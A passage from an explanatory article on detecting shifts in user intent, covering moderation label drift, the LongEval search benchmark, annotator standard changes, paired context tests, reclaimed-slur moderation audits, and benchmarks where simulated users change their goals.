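On the moderation platform, detection would depend heavily on how the program clusters messages. A window of 1,000 messages contains 100 with w. If these form a separate cluster, the inspector treats all of them according to a single label. After the shift, that label is "insult" in 60% of windows, so an alarm would probably follow soon. But it is also "insult" in 5% of windows before the shift, which could cause false alarms. If the program groups messages by topic, the messages with w are scattered across clusters, and the expert may see none of them. CDSeer relies on inputs in the same cluster usually having the same label, but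 after an intent shift even identical texts may have different labels.

### A search benchmark with new labels every month

LongEval, a yearly competition for search engines, is the largest public attempt to renew a benchmark regularly. Its main data come from the French search engine Qwant, in monthly snapshots from June 2022 to August 2023. Each snapshot contains web pages, the queries people typed, and relevance labels. A *click model* estimates the labels from people's clicks, allowing for their tendency to look mainly at the top results.

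In the 2025 competition, teams could use the labels up to February 2023 to build their systems, which then had to search six later snapshots. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, report the results as nDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the most relevant pages are near the top of the first ten results. Almost every system scored lower in August than in March. These are the scores of two of the best systems, named after their teams, and of BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by how well their words match the query:

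| System | March | May | August | Drop, March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 22% |
| RACOON | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 33% |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 10% |

The drop in the last column reflects both changes in the system's usefulness and changes in how hard the month's searches were. The organisers therefore also compare each system with BM25, which is run on the same pages and queries. RISE scored 73% higher than BM25 in March and 50% higher in August. The *delta relative improvement* is the difference between these leads, 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, and 0 would mean the lead was stable. For RACOON, it is 0.94 − 0.45 = 0.49.

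The *effect ratio* is the later lead in points divided by the earlier one. For RISE, it is (0.381 − 0.254) / (0.487 − 0.282) = 0.62, so the system kept 62% of its lead. RACOON kept 43%. The published values differ slightly because the organisers leave out queries for which BM25 found nothing.

RACOON used relevance information from earlier months. So did a baseline that moves up pages that people had clicked on before for the same query, and its score fell by 29%. Old labels may have lost value because searchers wanted something else or because the pages had changed or disappeared. Both systems were still among the top three in August, so old labels remained useful. All the systems also ranked nearly the same in March and August, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89.

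None of these measures isolates intent. Comparing a system with BM25 removes some of the effect of a harder month, but BM25 and a more advanced system may respond differently to new pages. The queries also vary from month to month, and only 124 appear in all of the first three snapshots, from June, July and September 2022. Keller, Breuer and Schaer compared systems on these queries alone in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024). BM25's nDCG on the same queries rose from 0.269 in June to 0.272 in July and 0.306 in September.

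By September, more than a third of the 1.57 million pages from June had gone. In a separate study of changing test collections, Keller and colleagues kept the June labels and changed only the pages, using those from July. BM25's score for a single query typically changed by about 0.14, half its average score. New pages alone can cause large changes in scores, and nobody has worked out how much of the remaining change is due to intent.

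A closer test would compare labels only for queries and pages that are identical in both months, much as Kulkarni and colleagues did with human raters. This would be possible because about 85% of July's pages were already present in June with the same length. However, a page can also lose clicks because a better one has appeared beside it, so human judgements would still be needed.

A second task in 2025, searching for scientific papers, shows why a change in score may not reflect a change in intent. One system's nDCG@10 rose from 0.102 to 0.292 between a snapshot from November and December 2024 and another from January 2025. Researchers' intentions are unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks. The first test had 99 queries and the second 492, and the papers also differed.

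According to CLEF, the conference that hosts the competition, the 2026 edition concentrates on scholarly search and models of its users. LongEval's website lists four tasks, including simulating users and generating answers from retrieved papers, but no longer lists web search. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026), a participant's paper, describes three snapshots with labels based on how often people clicked each document. Scholarly search is probably a worse place to look for intent shifts than web search, where a news event can change what people want overnight.

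### Clicks, corrections and complaints

Users give hints about what they meant, such as clicks, without being asked. These hints are not strictly labels, but they are easy to collect.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Which of the available results looked useful | Seconds | People click on what is near the top, and cannot click on what is missing |
| Repeated requests | That the first answer was unsatisfactory, and often what the user wanted instead | Seconds to minutes | People who give up leave no trace, and some are only exploring |
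| Corrections, such as "I meant the game" | The intent, almost directly | Seconds to minutes | Only some users bother, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed |
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt somebody | Hours to weeks | They depend on how angry, organised or hopeful people are |

A repeated request is especially informative for short queries. If people who type "earthquake" increasingly follow it with "earthquake news", they are stating in the second query the intent they left out of the first.

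Complaints can reveal a large shift quickly. Suppose the moderation platform handles 100,000 messages a day, and recipients report 2% of the insults that get through. If the insults containing w that the classifier misses rise from 500 to 6,000 a day, reports about them rise from 10 to 120. But if people notice that reporting achieves nothing and the reporting rate falls to 0.2%, the platform receives only 12 reports a day, and the shift is almost invisible. The platform can't tell from the number of reports alone whether the number of missed insults or the reporting rate has changed.

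The system's decisions also determine which signals the platform receives. If the platform retrains the classifier to treat every use of w as an insult and hides the messages containing it, recipients cannot complain about them. The only remaining signal is appeals from friendly senders, many of whom will stop using the word instead of appealing. To keep learning what w means, the platform would have to send a random share of the hidden messages to human reviewers.

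For these reasons, signals from use are better for choosing what to label than for measuring a shift. A sudden increase in reports about messages with w gives the platform reason to suspect w, so it can label 13 of those messages instead of hundreds of random ones. This resembles the method of Yu and colleagues, except that the first alarm depends on how people responded, so it can react to a pure intent shift. An organised campaign of false reports could also trigger the alarm, but labelling the messages would expose that.

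### When the annotators change too

Fresh labels come from people, whose standards can also change. Some of the variation is inconsistency. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had annotators label the same items twice in four language tasks, and the annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Random contradictions add noise, which larger samples can average out. A change in annotators' standards that shifts labels in one direction is worse, because it looks like a change in intent.

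Grading can itself change the criteria a grader applies. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports that people judging the outputs of language models needed criteria to grade them, but worked out those criteria partly by grading. The paper calls this *criteria drift*. Someone who labels 500 messages may therefore apply a different rule to the last hundred than to the first, even though the messages and guidelines haven't changed.

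People's standards can also depend on how common something is. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide whether dots were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. They also judged innocuous requests unethical once unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned them and paid them to resist it. If the effect also works in the other direction, annotators who see more and more insults that use w may become lenient about borderline ones, and the platform would underestimate the shift.

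Control items can separate a change of standards from a change of intent. Suppose the annotators made no mistakes in the first round. In the second, they still recognise every insult, but they have become stricter and mark a share f of harmless messages as insults. If s is the true share of insults among messages with w, they report

m = s + (1 − s) · f

To estimate f, the platform can mix old messages that it knows to be harmless into the new batch without marking them. It then calculates s = (m − f) / (1 − f).

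| What has changed | Harmless controls marked as insults | Messages with w marked as insults | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the standards | 10% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Only the intents | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 10% | 64% | 60% |

Without controls, hostile uses in the first row would seem to have nearly tripled. But the correction depends on how accurately f is estimated. With 100 controls, an observed 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points. This makes little difference in the last row, where the true share could be between 57% and 63%, but in the first row it could be between 0% and 11%, so the platform could not tell a small intent shift from none.

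Like anchor items, the controls must be affected by the annotators' standards in the same way as the messages of interest. Messages without w show whether annotators have become stricter in general. But annotators who have recently learned the hostile sense of w may mark friendly messages with w as insults while judging all others as before. To measure that, the platform needs old messages with w whose friendly intent is well documented, for example because the recipient thanked the sender.

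The platform can also avoid comparing two rounds of labelling by having one group of annotators judge old and new messages in a single session, in random order and without dates, so that the same standards apply to both. Including a fixed proportion of old messages also keeps the number of insults they see from growing with each round. Like the then-test in health research, this method has the weakness that people judge the past with present knowledge. An annotator who joined the platform last year may never have seen anybody use w kindly, and will need the surrounding conversation to recognise that use.

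## Tests that keep the words and change the context

A person who reads "Nice one, w" together with the messages before it can often tell whether the sender meant it kindly. A classifier given the same messages could use them in the same way or ignore them. The platform can check by giving it the same sentence in two contexts that call for different answers. Few benchmarks do this, and many instead change the words and keep the context.

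### Same or different words, same or different intent

Any two test items fall into one of four cells:

| | Same intent | Different intent |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | A repeated item, so the answer should stay the same | One sentence in two contexts, so the answer should change |
| Different words | A rewording, so the answer should stay the same | Two unrelated items, so the answers usually differ |

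Most robustness tests compare an item with a rewording of it. Testing for an intent shift requires keeping the words and changing the context. A model should pass both kinds of test, because one that ignores context can handle every rewording and still misread words whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) describe BenchDrift, which tests models on reworded benchmark problems. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-Hard (mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). One language model reworded each problem in about 20 ways, for instance by reordering the paragraphs or addressing the reader as a farmer. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the answer. Eight open models then answered the originals and the rewordings.

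In the table, the worst case counts a problem as solved only if the model answers the original and all its rewordings correctly. The best case counts it as solved if the model gets at least one of them right.

| Model and benchmark | Worst case | Original wording | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

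Over all models and benchmarks, the average gap between worst and best scores is 74.7 points, but much of that gap comes from testing 21 wordings of each problem. A model that answered each wording correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 21 right on only 34% of problems. Random guessing among four options would get at least one of the 21 right on 99.8% of problems. Strong models also lose more from rewording than they gain, largely because they have little room to improve. Phi-4, for example, had only 6.6 points left to gain on GSM8K.

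The results for single types of rewording are more informative. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when problems were broken into smaller questions, and 11.7% when the white space was changed. The most damaging types were largely the same across models. However, no person checked that the meaning had stayed the same. When Phi-4 failed a problem that had been broken into smaller questions, it replied that it had too little information, which would be the right answer if the rewording had dropped some of the numbers. When other models did the rewording, checking and marking, the average share of problems that a model first got right and then got wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%.

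Some tests of rewording don't check whether responses are correct. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) turned models' responses to equivalent prompts into vectors and measured the distances between them. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.65 for the older GPT-Neo. A model that always wrote the same sentence would score a perfect 0, so a measure of consistency alone can give a good score to a model whose responses don't depend on the prompt.

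### Why both members of a pair must be right

Suppose the platform collects 100 sentences containing w and puts each into a friendly context and a hostile one. The original classifier ignores the context and labels all 200 items "harmless". It is right on the 100 friendly items, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. If a pair counts as correct only when both its labels are right, the classifier scores 0.

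| Model | Single items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the context correctly in 60% of pairs and ignores it in the others | 80% | 60% |
| Always uses the context correctly | 100% | 100% |

Scoring by pairs distinguishes the first two models, which scoring by single items cannot do. If a model gets a share A of the single items right, where A is at least one half, its pair score lies between 2A − 1 and A. A model that gets 90% of single items right must have a pair score between 80% and 90%, so the choice of scoring matters much less for a very good model than for a mediocre one.

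The classifier's failure to account for context would be even harder to notice in a random sample of messages from before the shift, because it correctly classified 95% of those containing w.

BenchDrift's worst case applies the same rule to a whole group of rewordings, but it requires a model to give the same answer every time, whereas tests that change the context require the model to change its answer.

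### Building the pairs

The designer fixes a sentence and varies one fact about the situation.

| What varies | Sentence | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "Who won the U.S. Open?" | Late June, after the golf | Mid-September, after the tennis |
| Speaker | A post with a reclaimed slur | A member of the community writes to a friend | An outsider writes to a stranger |
| Earlier conversation | "That salamander is sick!" | A keeper says it has stopped eating | A friend shows a photo of its colours |

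Annotators then have to confirm that the right response differs between the two members of each pair. Each annotator should see only one member, since seeing both would reveal that the designer expects two answers. With five annotators for each member, the designer could keep a pair if at least four give the expected answer for each one. If the sentences were so unclear that everybody guessed between two labels, only 3.5% of pairs would pass. But this rule also removes cases on which people honestly disagree, so the finished test will be easier than interpreting real messages.

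A model can also pass such pairs without using the sentence. If the hostile context is always a quarrel, a classifier that labels everything after a quarrel as an insult will get every pair right. The designer can catch this by putting a second sentence, such as "See you at eight", into both contexts and giving credit only if all four items are labelled correctly. The second sentence is harmless in both contexts, so a classifier that judges only by the quarrel will mislabel it after the quarrel.

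A model can use the context and still fail a pair. For example, it may take the date into account but answer "golf" in September because it lacks information about when the tennis is played. Running the test again with the missing fact in the prompt would distinguish this from a failure to use the context.

### Tests that compare a word in two sentences

Linguists have for years used a related test, called word-in-context, in which a program reads two sentences that contain the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. TempoWiC, from 2022, added time to the test by using Twitter posts from different dates. TempoWiC is now mainly of historical interest, but models such as XL-LEXEME, which researchers use to measure semantic change, still use the format.

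These tests keep one word and change the rest of the sentence, so a program can often answer correctly from the topic alone. They also check only whether two meanings match. A program may detect that "sick" means different things in two posts about animals without identifying which animal is ill. SlangTrack, the 2026 collection of words with both slang and ordinary senses, is better in this respect because its annotators labelled each use separately. But its uses also come from different sentences, so it cannot show what a model does when the surrounding context is the only clue.

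### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a natural subject for pairs, because the same post can express pride or contempt depending on who wrote it. Chance and Chang audited systems on 100 posts for each of three slurs and found that none reliably agreed with community members. They asked the general models to label each use "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Three of the moderation systems can only flag or score a post, so Chance and Chang counted a flag or a high score from those systems as "derogatory".

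Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every value was negative. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

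WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post but still had an accuracy of 37%. If the test paired each reclaimed post with a derogatory one and gave credit only for classifying both correctly, WildGuard would score 0.

The definitions moved the labels from GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and Google's ShieldGemma towards the community's judgement, but made those from Llama 3 and WildChat worse. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not take definitions because their rules are fixed.

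ShieldGemma's F1 score for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy included a sentence allowing reclaimed language. Chance and Chang attribute this to a uniform drop in how often it predicted a violation, not to better interpretation of the posts. That seems slightly too harsh, because the average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Still, even the improved score is weak, since labeling every post "reclaimed" would give an F1 score of 2 × 0.59 / 1.59 = 0.74.

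"Reclamatory", a word from the added definitions, became the most distinctive term in the models' reasons for calling uses of the n-word derogatory. The models used the definitions' vocabulary to justify either answer.

The audit does not isolate the effect of context, because the reclaimed and derogatory posts share little besides a slur. It also does not vary the speaker. The annotators judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the community, although the author's membership often determines whether the post is derogatory. A paired version would show the same post twice with different information about its author.

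### Users who change their minds

In a conversation, the context can change within minutes. If a user asks for a program in Python and then decides on Java, an assistant that still writes Python is following an outdated intent. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether assistants adapt to such changes.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first of these tests, IntentFlux. The researchers took tasks with reliable graders, such as programming, mathematics and database queries, and split each into small requirements. A simulated user then adds, replaces and withdraws requirements over many turns, and finally asks for the answer without repeating the requirements that still apply. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, so that the grader would detect a model that still followed it.

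They compared these dialogues with a single message that states the final task directly. The table shows what share of 125 tasks earned full marks for four of the eight models.

| Model | Single message | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |

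The average over all eight models falls from 60% to 22%. Long conversations are hard for models even when the task stays the same, so the team built a control with the same number of turns, in which the user states the final task at the start and afterwards only confirms that nothing has changed. Length alone explains little of the loss, since the average score, which includes partial marks, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the control and 0.469 for the matching dialogues with changes.

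But the control leaves another explanation open. In the dialogues with changes, the model also has to assemble the task from pieces, which earlier studies found difficult even when the user never revises anything. In a second control, the user could reveal the requirements one at a time without changing any. Without it, we cannot say how much of the loss comes from outdated wishes.

Reminding the model of the current task only partly helped. On dialogues with a moderate number of changes, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367. The score rose to 0.467 when a second model kept a running list of the requirements still in force, and to 0.549 with a perfect list. Correct information about the final intent therefore closed only about 44% of the gap between 0.367 and 0.778. Zhang, Cao and colleagues also could not show that the list works better than a plain recap of the conversation with the same computing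 budget.

This comparison belongs in the bottom-left cell because the single message and the dialogue express the same final task in different words. A top-right version could end two dialogues with the same request but withdraw a requirement in only one of them. The retained requirements would suit this well because they already affect the right answer.

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) go further and let the user's goal change unannounced. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, covers online shopping and customer service for a shop and an airline. The user's first request has a flaw, such as a missing price limit. The agent may ask questions or propose a solution, but its chances are limited. A typical simulated user starts with 10 units of patience, and each question uses up 2 units and each rejected proposal 4.

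Meanwhile, the user may decide that the black jeans should be grey. The user does not report this, but answers later questions and judges later proposals by the new goal. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without these changes. The scores are averages out of 100 for agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column is for an agent that also learns from earlier tasks.

| Tasks | Never asks | Asks questions | Asks and learns |
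|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 61.6 → 52.5 | 62.5 → 54.8 | 62.7 → 58.0 |
| Shop's customer service | 73.4 → 49.9 | 86.9 → 67.6 | 86.4 → 71.4 |
| Airline's customer service | 56.9 → 46.6 | 62.5 → 55.3 | 63.1 → 59.5 |

Every agent did worse when goals could change. The differences between agents on the airline tasks are uncertain, because the scores there varied by several points from run to run.

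Drift-Bench++ briefly comes close to a pure intent shift. The standard user's goal has a 60% chance of changing at the first opportunity, which can come just before the user judges the agent's first proposal. The user could then reject a proposal from an agent that had understood the request perfectly, because of a change that no text had revealed. However, the rejection and the user's later answers give the agent clues about the change. In IntentFlux, the user states every change outright.

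Both benchmarks therefore pose an easier problem than the moderation platform faces. Most people who use w as an insult never meant it kindly, and those who did do not explain that their meaning has changed. No message comes with a correction or a rejection that the classifier could learn from.

The users in both benchmarks are also simulated. To check their assumptions, Zhang, Chao and colleagues had two model judges examine 16,596 sessions from a real but unnamed agent platform. Where the judges agreed, 23.7% of sessions showed some mismatch between request and intent. This figure covers badly expressed requests as well as changed goals, and the company does not release the data, so it is weak evidence of how often people change their minds.

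### When the text cannot settle the intent

When the words and context together aren't enough to show what the user meant, a system can ask, or give an answer that is acceptable under any of the possible meanings.

In Drift-Bench++, asking the user questions raised scores by 17.7 points on the shop's customer service tasks but by only 2.3 points in online shopping, with changing goals in both cases. Zhang, Chao and colleagues write that asking consistently improves performance, but with one of the seven published questioning methods they tried, the agent scored 45.6 in online shopping, while the agent that never asked scored 52.5. Scores also depended heavily on how willing users were to answer. With the simplest questioning method, the agent scored 77.3 on the shop's tasks when users readily gave information and 41.3 when they avoided answering.

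Asking users what they meant is of little use on the moderation platform, where senders have a reason to deny an insult. It works better for a search engine or an assistant, because users want these systems to understand them.

The alternative, which OpenAI used in its 2025 work on "safe completions", is to judge the answer instead of guessing the intent. Earlier training mostly taught models to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on how harmful it looked. The newer training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together may be a careful parent or may want to hurt somebody. A warning not to mix bleach with acids helps the parent and tells the other person little that isn't on the bottle's label.

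An assistant that receives the one-word query "earthquake" can explain earthquakes, report the news, do both, or ask which the user wants. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a fully satisfied user scores the response 1 and a disappointed one scores it 0. Every user finds an answer that covers both topics a little tedious and scores it 0.80. Asking leads to the right answer 95% of the time, but the annoyance of being asked lowers the score by 0.10, so asking averages 0.85.

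| What the assistant does | When 95% want an explanation | When 40% want an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explains earthquakes | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Reports the news | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Covers both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Asks first | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last two values don't depend on the mix of intents, so an intent shift cannot lower them. However, the result is somewhat worse while the old mix lasts.

An assistant that chooses the best option for the old mix will explain earthquakes and never ask users what they mean. After the shift, it will keep explaining, with a score of 0.40, and have no way to discover the change. It would do better to ask a random 1% of users from the beginning. Under the old mix, this lowers the average score by only 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.001 per query, and 10,000 queries yield up to 100 new labels a day.

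An answer that suits every known intent still works when the proportions of those intents change, but it does not protect against an intent that nobody has thought of. If people start typing "earthquake" to find a new film of that name, an answer covering the science and the news won't give them what they want. For some decisions, no answer suits every intent. The platform can show or remove "Nice one, w", and either choice will be wrong for some senders. It could compromise by hiding doubtful messages behind a click, so that recipients can decide whether to read them.

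### Only for meanings the designers know

A high pair score doesn't guarantee high accuracy in use, because the designers choose sentences for which the context decides the answer, and in ordinary traffic it often doesn't. Suppose 40% of the messages with w follow an informative conversation, and the classifier gets 90% of these right. For the rest it has only the text, and it does best after the shift by calling them all insults, which is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on messages with w is then 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 72%.

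The pairs can also become outdated, like any fixed test set. If w becomes so offensive that friends stop using it among themselves, the "harmless" label on a friendly example may no longer be right.

Above all, someone has to know that a word has two meanings before they can write a pair for it. The platform could write 500 pairs for 50 ambiguous words and find a classifier that passes them all. If another word acquires a hostile sense next month, or a group agrees on a new code, none of those pairs will contain that use. The designers can add it only after they learn of it from new labels or from a complaint by someone who was insulted.
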